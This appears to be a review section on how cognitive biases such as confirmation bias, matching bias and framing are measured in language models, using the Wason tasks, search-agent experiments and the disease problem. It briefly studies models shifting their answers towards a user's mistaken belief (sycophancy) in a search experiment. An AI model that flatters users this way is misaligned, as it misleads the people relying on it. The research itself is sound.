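Studies from before 2025 mostly tested whether language models, like people, do better on realistic rules. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the study designs show how much the form of the question affects the result.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems so that models couldn't recall the answers from published experiments. One realistic rule was that passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport. The arbitrary rules linked unrelated properties, such as plural words and positive emotions, and a third set used invented words. They tested five models: Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. They also gave the problems to 625 people in a first round and 360 in a second, which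 offered a bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer.

People and models had to choose exactly two cards, which gave them a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly. The people as a group did not do significantly better than chance, even with the bonus. The slowest 15 percent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only on the realistic rules. All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

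People and models also made different errors. People most often chose the P and Q cards. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as matching bias, but confirmation bias would lead to the same choice for rules without negation, like these. The models chose that pair less often than people did, and more often combined not-P with either Q or not-Q, which neither bias predicts. Because the experiment required choosing two cards, it could not show whether models turn over P alone, one of the most common human errors.

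The models' errors also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. They didn't ask the models to write anything. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each possible answer, and then corrected for answers that are likely in any context:

score = P(answer given the problem) / P(answer given a neutral prompt)

Suppose a model gives "A and 3" a probability of 40 percent after the problem and 20 percent after a neutral prompt, while "A and 7" gets 30 percent and 10 percent. Dividing the first probability by the second gives scores of 2 and 3, so the researcher records the correct answer, even though the model would write the wrong one more often. Without this correction, the models' errors were in some cases closer to those of people. The models did better with realistic rules under both methods, so that finding is safer.

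Seals and Shalin used the same correction with smaller models. They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters each (Guanaco, MPT, BLOOM and Falcon) on 350 problems, 325 of their own and 25 from Lampinen and colleagues' project. The models solved about 30 percent of the problems with social rules, where chance was again one in six. Like people, they did better on social rules than on other realistic ones, but their advantage was far smaller. Neither the familiarity of the rule nor the choice of model made a detectable difference. Adding descriptions of what was on the front or back of each card did not help.

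People almost always turn over at least one of the two cards about the "if" part of the rule. The models often turned over neither, especially when the rule was arbitrary. Neither matching bias nor confirmation bias explains those answers, since both would lead to choosing a card for the "if" part.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also gave their seven models a postal version of the task, in which a letter to the USA needs a stamp of at least 90 cents. People usually find the postal version easier, but the models did no better on it than on the abstract version. In the abstract version, the models were asked which cards "could violate the rule above". This wording is a strong hint to look for counterexamples, the step most people miss, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model would have looked for them unprompted.

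In a later study, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found errors more like those people make. They asked twelve models sixteen questions, including the card problem, 100 times each and classed every answer as rational, human-like or other. The models are older than the publication date suggests because the project began in 2023. For the four main models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, every answer to the card problem was either correct or the typical human error. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly more than half the time. These models did not make the erratic choices of the 7-billion-parameter ones, though the solution to such a well-known problem may have been in their training data.

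### What reasoning models choose

The clearest test to distinguish matching bias from confirmation bias in models is *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers wrote 80 deontic and 80 descriptive problems, with 20 of each kind for each of the four versions of the rule in Evans's design. A model could choose any number of cards, and its answer counted as correct only if it chose exactly the right two.

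Abe and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and five models without that training, which had to answer at once. The table gives the results when the prompt contained no worked examples. Its last two columns cover the confirming card, which makes the "then" part of a descriptive rule true. This card is the 3 if the rule says "then 3" and the 7 if it says "then not 3", and it is never part of the answer they count as correct. Confirmation bias predicts high figures in both columns, while matching bias predicts a high figure only when the rule names the card.

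| Model | Deontic rules correct | Descriptive rules correct | Confirming card chosen when named | Confirming card chosen when not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67.5% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 100% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| **Other models** | | | | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
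| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 50% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 67.5% | 20% |

All nine models did better on deontic rules, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. The errors of the five models without reasoning training clearly fit matching bias (choosing the cards named in the rule) better than confirmation bias. Gemma 3 27B chose the confirming card 70 percent of the time when the rule named it and almost never when it didn't. A model with confirmation bias would have chosen it in both cases.

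The evidence for reasoning models is much weaker. On deontic rules, gpt-oss-20B shows the matching pattern, choosing the confirming card 52.5 percent of the time when the rule named it and 7.5 percent when it didn't. The other three never chose that card. When the "if" part contained a negation, gpt-oss-20B still chose the correct card for that part 80 to 90 percent of the time, where pure matching would have led it to the other one, so it wasn't simply ignoring the word "not". Abe and colleagues write that the confirming card was not chosen more often than the card that could break the rule, but in their table it was for one of the four forms, by 60 percent to 40.

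On descriptive rules, all four reasoning models chose the confirming card slightly more often when the rule did not name it, which is the opposite of matching. Abe and colleagues note this exception without explaining it. Their materials suggest a possible reason. One rule says that any card without a musical note has no word for a feeling on its other side. The cards include the words "Sad" and "Fast". The official answer excludes "Fast", and both gpt-oss models lost the point for turning it over. But the "Fast" card doesn't show a musical note, so the rule, taken literally, applies to it, and a feeling word on its back would break the rule. The card is safe to ignore only if every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, and the example prompt that Abe and colleagues print doesn't state this.

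The same ambiguity affects rules without negation. If a spiral must have a primary colour on its opposite side, a card showing a triangle would break the rule if it had a spiral on its back. With descriptive rules of this kind, gpt-oss-120B chose the card that makes the "if" part false, such as the triangle, 40 percent of the time. It never made the usual human mistake of choosing the confirming card. When both parts of the rule contained a negation, it also chose the confirming card, such as "Fast", 45 percent of the time. Together these extra choices account for 17 of its 24 errors on descriptive rules. The literal reading doesn't explain everything, since it would require all four cards when only the "if" part has a negation, and the model rarely chose all four. Still, many of these answers may be careful readings of an incomplete instruction. The deontic problems mostly avoid the ambiguity,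 because a card about the weather obviously has something else on the back. Part of the gap between the two kinds of rule may therefore come from the wording, and a version that states what is on each side would settle whether it does.

Asking the other models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.5 to 83.8 percent on deontic rules but lowered it from 52.5 to 45 percent on descriptive ones. Gemma 3 27B got worse on both.

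These are open models with at most 120 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest systems of late 2026 would answer. On deontic rules, the stronger models tested leave little room to measure a change. gpt-oss-120B answers correctly every time, so steering can't reduce its bias there, and a researcher trying to increase the bias would first have to push the model away from its consistent answer.

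### What a steering experiment should record

A participant can turn over or leave each of the four cards, so there are 16 possible answers. Scoring answers only as right or wrong treats the 15 wrong ones as the same. Suppose steering lowers a model's accuracy from 60 to 40 percent. The model may be choosing the A and the 3 more often, which would make it more biased in the way Wason described. But it may instead be choosing only the A, choosing all four cards, or failing to give a usable answer.

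Partial credit doesn't solve this. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people for building simulated versions of them, includes a card problem and scores it by the number of correct responses. If this means one point for each card that a person rightly turns over or rightly leaves, then turning over the A and the 3, all four cards, or none of them scores two out of four. Turning over only the A scores three, although it is one of the two most common human errors. Anyone who wanted to simulate Wason's participants would need to know which cards each person chose.

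A model's final selection can conflict with its own explanation. In the postal task, the explanation from Google's Bard correctly included both letters that had to be checked, the one to the USA and the one with a 50-cent stamp, but its final answer was only the letter to the USA. From the selection alone, this would look like the human error of picking P alone, even though Bard's explanation included the card that people miss. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi could put such cases in a separate category because they had kept the explanations. A steering experiment on a model that writes before it answers also needs to record both the explanation and the final answer, since the intervention could change the reasoning, the final answer or only the agreement between them.

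Researchers also need to record the form of the rule. A model that matches in half of its answers and reasons correctly in the rest gets 50 percent on "if A, then 3" and 100 percent on "if A, then not 3", where matching gives the correct answer. If steering makes it match every time, its accuracy falls to 0 percent on the first rule and stays at 100 percent on the second. A model that looked for confirmation every time would get 0 percent on both. The last two models score the same on the first rule, the textbook version, so researchers who use only that rule could report that they had set a model's confirmation bias when they had actually changed how it processes the word "not".

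## How is confirmation bias tested when evidence has to be sought or weighed?

In the selection task, the experimenter supplies the hypothesis and lays out all the possible evidence, and the participant chooses once. Wason had earlier devised a task closer to a real investigation, in which people form their own hypothesis, choose a test, see the result and choose again.

### Guessing the rule behind 2, 4, 6

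In this experiment from 1960, the experimenter told participants that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. After each proposal, the experimenter said whether the triple fitted. Participants wrote down their reason for each choice and announced the rule when they felt sure of it.

Suppose a participant suspects that the rule is numbers that go up by two. They propose 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and the experimenter says "yes" each time. When the participant announces their rule, the experimenter says it is wrong. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. The participant never tried a triple that broke their own rule, such as 2, 4, 7, which would have exposed the mistake because it also gets a "yes".

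Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants (21 percent) got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 found it in the end. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives his figures for how people tested their guesses. The six who were right first time tried an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that fitted it. The others averaged 0.24, or about one contradicting triple for every four that fitted.

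### When testing positive cases makes sense

Wason thought that most participants were seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that they were using a strategy that often works well. They call it positive testing, which means trying cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is right. Someone who proposes 8, 10, 12 expects a "yes", but would learn a lot from a "no". Whether a "no" is possible depends on how the guess relates to the hidden rule. For the guess "numbers that go up by two", there are three possibilities:

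| Hidden rule | Compared with the guess | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Wider | Never | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Never |

The first row is Wason's task. The triples that go up by two are a subset of the increasing triples, so every positive test gets a "yes". Wason chose the rule and the opening example to produce this situation. Even a negative test doesn't always help, since 6, 4, 2 gets a "no" under both the wrong guess and the actual rule.

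Outside the laboratory people don't know which row they are in, but they may know how common the property is. If the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, then

P(positive test refutes) / P(negative test refutes) = (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of all cases with the property. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. The hypothesis wrongly includes 40 healthy people and misses 40 sick ones. A positive test examines someone from the group of 100 and has a 40 percent chance of finding an error. A negative test examines someone from the other 900 and has a 4.4 percent chance, nine times lower. As in Oaksford and Chater's account of the selection task, the argument depends on the property being rare.

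The share of positive tests describes a testing strategy, but it is good evidence of a harmful bias only if the researcher knows that positive tests can't reveal the error.

### Models looking for a rule

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) has 100 games built around the nested case. It uses categories instead of numbers because models have very likely read about the 2, 4, 6 task. In one game, the model sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a *Tarsius glis* (a small primate). All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animals". A model that guesses "vertebrates" has to try something like a wasp, a squid and a worm to find out that its guess is too narrow. The model has 20 turns, and a second copy of it judges the proposals.

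The model states a hypothesis before each test, and that statement counts as its belief. The bias score is the share of its tests that are positive. The best of the twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75 percent of the games, and 27.3 percent of its tests were positive. Among the models without reasoning training, between 66 and 82 percent of tests were positive, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41 percent of the games. Across all twelve, models that ran more positive tests tended to solve fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

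Bad guesses also caused failures. In 92 percent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as all the words beginning with the same letter. More negative tests would help it reject such a rule, but wouldn't by themselves suggest a better one.

Jhaveri and colleagues kept the numbers but varied the rules. Each game opens with a triple that fits four rules, any of which may be the hidden one. In the triple 79, 43, 31, for example, all the numbers are prime, all are positive, none is larger than the one before it, and at least one is prime. The model then alternates between guessing and testing for 45 rounds. Its latest guess counts as its belief, and the score is Wason's ratio of tests that contradict the belief to tests that fit it. They ran eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they tested each with reasoning on and off. All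 eleven had a ratio below 1, so they mostly ran positive tests. Success rates ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This ratio is harder to interpret than the score in *FALSIFYBENCH*, because the hidden rule isn't always wider than the guess. A model that guesses "descending" when the rule is "all prime" can discover its error with a positive test such as 9, 8, 6. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, which means more bias by Wason's measure, but raised the share of rules it found from 33 to 41 percent.

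Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions from research on people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal gives the name DAX to triples that fit the hidden rule and MED to all others, and asks for both rules. Klayman and Ha explain why these labels help people. They go on testing positive cases, but now they do so for two rules, and any example of MED is also a test outside DAX. The table shows average success, calculated from the results for each model:

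| | No added instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42 to 56 percent, therefore covers only the models with reasoning. Reasoning made a large difference for Qwen3-32B. Think-in-Opposites raised its success from 41 to 61 percent and the ratio from 0.14 to 0.54 when it used reasoning, but Dual-Goal cut its success from 33 to 10 percent when it did not.

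The effect of an instruction can also be trained into the weights. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on tests that each model had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, but with the instruction removed. Afterwards the models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. The smaller model also got better at correcting itself in mathematics. With up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60 percent of the problems in one competition set, up from 33 percent. The larger model showed no clear gain. But repeating a failed solution only loosely resembles confirmation bias, and the training may simply have made the smaller model's attempts more varied.

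### Choosing evidence and judging it

In these games every answer is "yes" or "no", so only the choice of tests can be biased. Most evidence also needs judging, and a prior view can affect both which evidence is chosen and how it is judged. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), a study of people using search systems built on language models, defines selective exposure as a systematic preference for information that agrees with one's existing view. CoBRA's article-choice items concern selective exposure. Biased assimilation means judging evidence more leniently when it agrees with one's view, which can happen even to someone who reads everything.

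Lord, Ross and Lepper tested biased assimilation in 1979 with 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't, so nobody could avoid the unwelcome evidence. One method compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped which method produced which result for half the students, so a difference in quality between the methods could not explain how students rated the studies.

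Each side rated the study that supported its own view as more convincing and better conducted. Both also said their views had become stronger, although they had read the same mixed evidence.

Doubting a surprising result can be rational. If a thermometer in a fridge reads 60 degrees, the thermometer is probably broken. Becoming more certain after reading evidence that points both ways is harder to justify. However, the students themselves reported how their views had shifted, which is weaker evidence of this change than a comparison of attitudes recorded before and after.

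### Beliefs in a chain of thought

The researchers could ask the students about opinions they already held. For a model, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) defines belief as the probabilities the model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question when it answers immediately. The paper measures the strength of that belief by the uncertainty H from the selection-task calculation, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. With two options, probabilities of 95 and 5 percent give 0.29, a strong belief, while 60 and 40 percent give 0.97, a weak one.

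The model then writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. Wan and colleagues split this process in two:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Here Q is the question, B the belief, R the written reasoning and A the answer. The belief can affect which reasons the model writes down, and then how closely its answer follows them. To score the first stage, Wan and colleagues measured features of the reasoning, such as its length, and used four other models to label which answer it supported. To score the second, they checked whether the final answer was the one the reasoning supported.

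The experiments tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. In the main analysis, of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, stronger beliefs were associated with shorter reasoning, fewer arguments against the other options and more support for the initial answer. An unbiased model could show much the same pattern, because an easy question produces a confident answer, needs little explanation and has the same solution before and after reasoning. Confident wrong answers also tended to stay the same after reasoning, which is more suggestive of bias, though a misleading question might mislead the model both times.

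Another experiment, by Wan and colleagues, is closer to the death-penalty study. They gave Mistral and OLMo each other's reasoning on questions where that reasoning contradicted the receiving model's direct answer. On the common-sense questions, Mistral followed OLMo's reasoning 51 percent of the time when its own belief was strong and 83 percent when it was weak. OLMo followed Mistral's reasoning 50 and 78 percent of the time, respectively. The score measures whether a model followed the argument, not whether the argument was right. A model that knows the answer should reject a bad argument, so these figures show that models resist contrary reasoning more when their beliefs are strong, but not that the resistance is an error.

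### Following the evidence through a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separate the search for evidence from its use in ten models, including recent commercial systems. They made up 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and works, so a model can't answer from memory. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time support the right author, and three later documents support a wrong one. The model has eight actions to search or open documents.

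In one condition, the model receives only the question. In another, the user adds that they think the answer is Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the model to check. Corvane is the wrong author, and this suggestion stands in for the prior belief. Xiao and Yu then record whether a search returned any document supporting the right author, whether the model opened one, and whether its final answer was correct. The first three columns show how the user's wrong belief changed these rates, in percentage points. The last column shows how accuracy changed when Xiao and Yu kept the user's wrong belief in the prompt but also told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering.

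| Model | Counter-evidence found | Counter-evidence opened | Correct answers | Effect of instruction on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −55.0 | −43.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −41.0 | −42.5 | −42.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −32.5 | −34.0 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | −1.5 | −21.2 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −21.5 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

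Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 points of accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable harm. Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, which looks like selective exposure. The wrong author's name appeared in 79 percent of Luna's searches, compared with 14 percent when the user stated no belief. However, the search tool matches keywords, so a model that typed the name to check the claim would also get one-sided results. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but didn't open it. GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened it and still gave more wrong answers, which is closer to biased assimilation. When MiniMax had opened counter-evidence, it gave the wrong author about 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when the user stated no belief.

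The instruction almost completely restored Sol's accuracy. GLM-5 gained more accuracy than it had lost, so the instruction must have done more than cancel the user's influence, though GLM-5 opened hardly any more counter-evidence. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often but became less accurate. A researcher who scored only the documents opened would have counted that as a success. Another instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate, raised Sol's accuracy by 21 points and Qwen3-Next's by 1.5, but lowered MiniMax's by 12.5. Xiao and Yu describe these trials, which covered only six models, as exploratory.

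### Confirming a belief or agreeing with the user

A model may look for evidence about Maren Corvane because the hypothesis now guides its search. It may also treat the user as a reliable source, or show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their results fit all three explanations. They also had models state their own hypothesis before searching, which changed accuracy by −6.0 to +9.5 points. These effects are much smaller than the largest ones from a user's wrong belief, so the user's involvement may well matter. But a model's guess about a fictional author may not name either candidate in the documents, so the two conditions differ in more than who proposed the hypothesis.

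A cleaner design would first find out what the model believes by asking the question several times in fresh conversations with no user opinion. The researcher would keep the questions on which it consistently answers X, and then present the same balanced evidence for X and Y under three conditions:

| User's stated view | Confirmation bias favours | Agreement with the user favours |
|---|---|---|
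| None | X | Neither |
| X | X | X |
| Y | X | Y |

The two can't be distinguished in the second row, and they conflict in the third. Wan and colleagues' experiments belong in the first row, because the belief comes from the model's own answers and no user expresses a view.

If the facts are fictional and the model has no prior belief about them, a researcher can change only the source of the wrong hypothesis, attributing it to the user, a stranger or the model's own earlier notes. Xiao and Yu used this kind of control when they tested the sunk-cost effect, describing the same record of fruitless searching as either the model's own work or a previous assistant's. They found no detectable difference in how often models changed direction. They did not vary the source of the wrong hypothesis.

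The distinction matters for steering because a vector that made a model distrust its users would also improve its score when the user is wrong. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, and a distrustful model could lose that benefit. Testing the steered model with both right and wrong suggestions would reveal the loss.

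## When does a change of wording change a model's choice?

A user's mistaken opinion can mislead a model, as it did in the search for the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Even when a prompt contains no opinion, describing the outcomes differently can shift the model's choice. Researchers use the word "framing" for several such effects, and a method that changes one won't necessarily change the others.

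### Three kinds of framing

The usual classification comes from *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998) by Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth.

- Risky-choice framing concerns a choice between a sure option and a gamble, with the outcomes described as gains or as losses. The disease problem is the standard example.
- Attribute framing concerns one property of one thing. People rate minced beef more highly when they read that it is 75 percent lean than when they read that it is 25 percent fat.
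- Goal framing concerns a recommendation, which can promise a benefit for following it or warn of a loss for ignoring it. A leaflet can tell people that sunscreen keeps their skin healthy, or that going without it damages their skin. According to research that Huang and colleagues cite, gain wording works better for preventing illness and loss wording for detecting it.

Only risky-choice framing involves a sure option, so it has its own measure:

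F = P(sure option | gain wording) − P(sure option | loss wording)

For the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study, F = 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50, or 50 percentage points. A value of zero means that the wording makes no difference on average. A model that always takes the sure option and one that always gambles both score zero, so F does not measure how cautious a model is. A negative value means that the model chooses the sure option more often under loss wording, the opposite of the human pattern.

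Each wording needs its own participants, because someone who has just chosen under one wording may notice that the other describes the same programmes, or may repeat their first choice to be consistent. A similar problem arises when a language model sees both wordings in one conversation, because it computes its second answer from text that includes its first. Each wording therefore needs a new conversation, on a service that doesn't store memories between conversations.

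### Why people switch

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is prospect theory, which they published in 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. The word "saved" invites a comparison with everyone dying, so 200 survivors look like a gain. The word "die" invites a comparison with nobody dying, so 400 deaths look like a loss. A common formula for the subjective value of x lives is

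v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −λ|x|^0.88 for losses

The exponent is Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate from 1992, and λ is loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses. Leaving λ aside, the value of each option is the value of its outcome multiplied by its probability:

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 |
| Losses | −(400^0.88) = −194.9 | −(2/3 × 600^0.88) = −185.6 |

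The sure option is better under gain wording. Under loss wording the gamble is better, with a value of −185.6 against −194.9 for the sure option. Loss aversion does not contribute to the switch. If λ is set to 2.25, another of the 1992 estimates, the values become −417.7 for the gamble and −438.5 for the sure option, so the gamble is still better.

The full theory also replaces each probability p with a weight, because people tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones:

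w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) fitted a model with this formula to the choices of 360 people and estimated γ at 0.79 for gambles with stated odds. A chance of one third then counts as 0.35 and a chance of two thirds as 0.61. The gamble's value becomes 98.4 under gain wording and −170.2 under loss wording. The model predicts the same choices as before, but a stronger preference for gambling with losses.

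### Does "200 people will be saved" mean exactly 200?

This calculation assumes that both wordings describe the same outcomes. But "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean "at least 200", just as someone with £20 can truthfully say that they have £10. "400 people will die" may likewise mean "at least 400". If a reader therefore expects the sure option to bring about 250 survivors under the first wording and about 450 deaths under the second, it is sensible to choose it under the first and the gamble under the second, because the gamble averages 200 survivors and 400 deaths.

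In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel reported that most people read the numbers as "at least", and that the framing effect disappeared when the options specified exact numbers. Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016). They used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach participants the information missing from the options, and those who understood that the remaining 400 would die still showed a strong framing effect. So the ambiguity may enlarge the effect in some experiments, but the effect doesn't depend on it.

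Experimenters can add the word "exactly" to a model's prompt without any drawback. Stating both outcomes, as in "200 will be saved and 400 will die", is less useful because it puts both frames into one prompt.

### GPT-3 and the first chatbots

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used the word "exactly" in the disease problem they gave to davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They varied the number of people at risk from 60 to 6,000 and the share that the sure option would save from one sixth to five sixths. The gamble's chance of saving everyone always equalled that share, so both options would save the same number of people on average. They also swapped the options' labels and positions, for a total of 704 prompts.

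| Share saved by the sure option | Chose it under "saved" | Chose it under "die" | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one half | 88.7% | 40.0% | 48.7 points |
| One half | 78.1% | 53.1% | 25.0 points |
| Above one half | 15.6% | 6.2% | 9.4 points |

The top row, which includes the original share of one third, comes very close to the students' 50 points. In the bottom row, GPT-3 nearly always gambled, whatever the wording. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, since the gamble becomes safer as its chance of success rises. But the sure option improves at the same rate. If it saves five sixths of the people, the formula above values it at 85 percent of saving everyone, compared with 83 percent for the gamble. A person who follows the formula should therefore still prefer the sure option. GPT-3 matched people on the textbook numbers, but its choices in the bottom row don't fit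 the theory that explains people's choices.

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, tested both wordings on ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and on those two and GPT-4 in August. In four of these five tests, the chatbot chose the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. In the August test, Bard chose the sure option under both.

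The study recorded only one answer per wording. A chatbot that picked at random would show the human pattern in a single test a quarter of the time, but would show it in at least four of five tests only about 1.6 percent of the time. The prompts are a bigger problem because they included an instruction to imagine being a human, and the loss version mentioned "a second group of subjects", which reveals that the question comes from an experiment.

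In its explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 justified the gamble by claiming that 400 certain deaths are worse than a worst case of 600. GPT-4 correctly calculated under each wording that the two programmes had the same average outcome, but its choice still changed with the wording. Correct arithmetic doesn't prevent a framing effect here because the averages are equal, so the choice has to depend on something else.

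### Six models that answer directly

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran the most careful recent test of risky-choice framing, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a sure option keeps one third of 600 units (or of $600,000), and a gamble keeps everything or nothing. Every scenario appears in both gain and loss wording, so that a model's greater willingness to gamble with forests than with people isn't mistaken for a framing effect.

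Chandramouli and Gernand switched off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so none of the six models reasoned before answering. Every run was a new conversation with the options in random order. In some runs, the model could look at as many as four of seven cards before choosing. The cards gave further details, such as costs, timing and the worst case. The table shows the results from 120 runs per wording in each condition.

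| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | F without cards | F with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |

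Without cards, four of the six models showed a larger framing effect than Tversky and Kahneman's students. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. Those who opened at most one card chose the sure option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. These figures aren't comparable with the models', because the students saw each scenario in only one wording and always saw the gain scenarios first.

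The cards seem to remove the framing effect in most of the models, but most of the details on them count against the gamble. The models already chose the sure option almost every time under gain wording, so a general push towards caution could raise that rate only under loss wording, which would shrink the gap. Chandramouli and Gernand also measured the effect of loss wording in log-odds, which for two options is the difference between their scores, z_A − z_B. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, loss wording lowered the log-odds of the sure option by about 2.1, both without cards and with up to four. A drop of 2.1 lowers the chance of choosing the sure option by 39 percentage points if that chance would otherwise be 50 percent, but by only 7 points if it would otherwise be 99 percent. By this measure, the wording affected Gemini as much with the cards as without them, and the model had only become more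 cautious.

Similarly, a steering vector that made a model more cautious would reduce F without making the model any less sensitive to wording, so researchers should report the share for each wording and the change in log-odds alongside F.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the effect that remained with cards came from one prompt, which described the outbreak as 400 certain deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option on that prompt in 73 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 66 percent, while both chose it in at least 96.7 percent of runs for every other scenario. That prompt is also the closest to the famous experiment. The models may have recognised it or reacted to the mention of deaths, but Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test which. They add that the two outbreak wordings may not be exact complements, which is the "at least" objection again.

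### Do reasoning models avoid the effect?

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and concluded that reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are highly sensitive. However, their test differs from the disease problem, which describes the same outcomes in two ways. In one item, the gain version offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version, as their appendix lists it, offers an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500, so the outcomes change along with the wording.

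Their score reflects this:

consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

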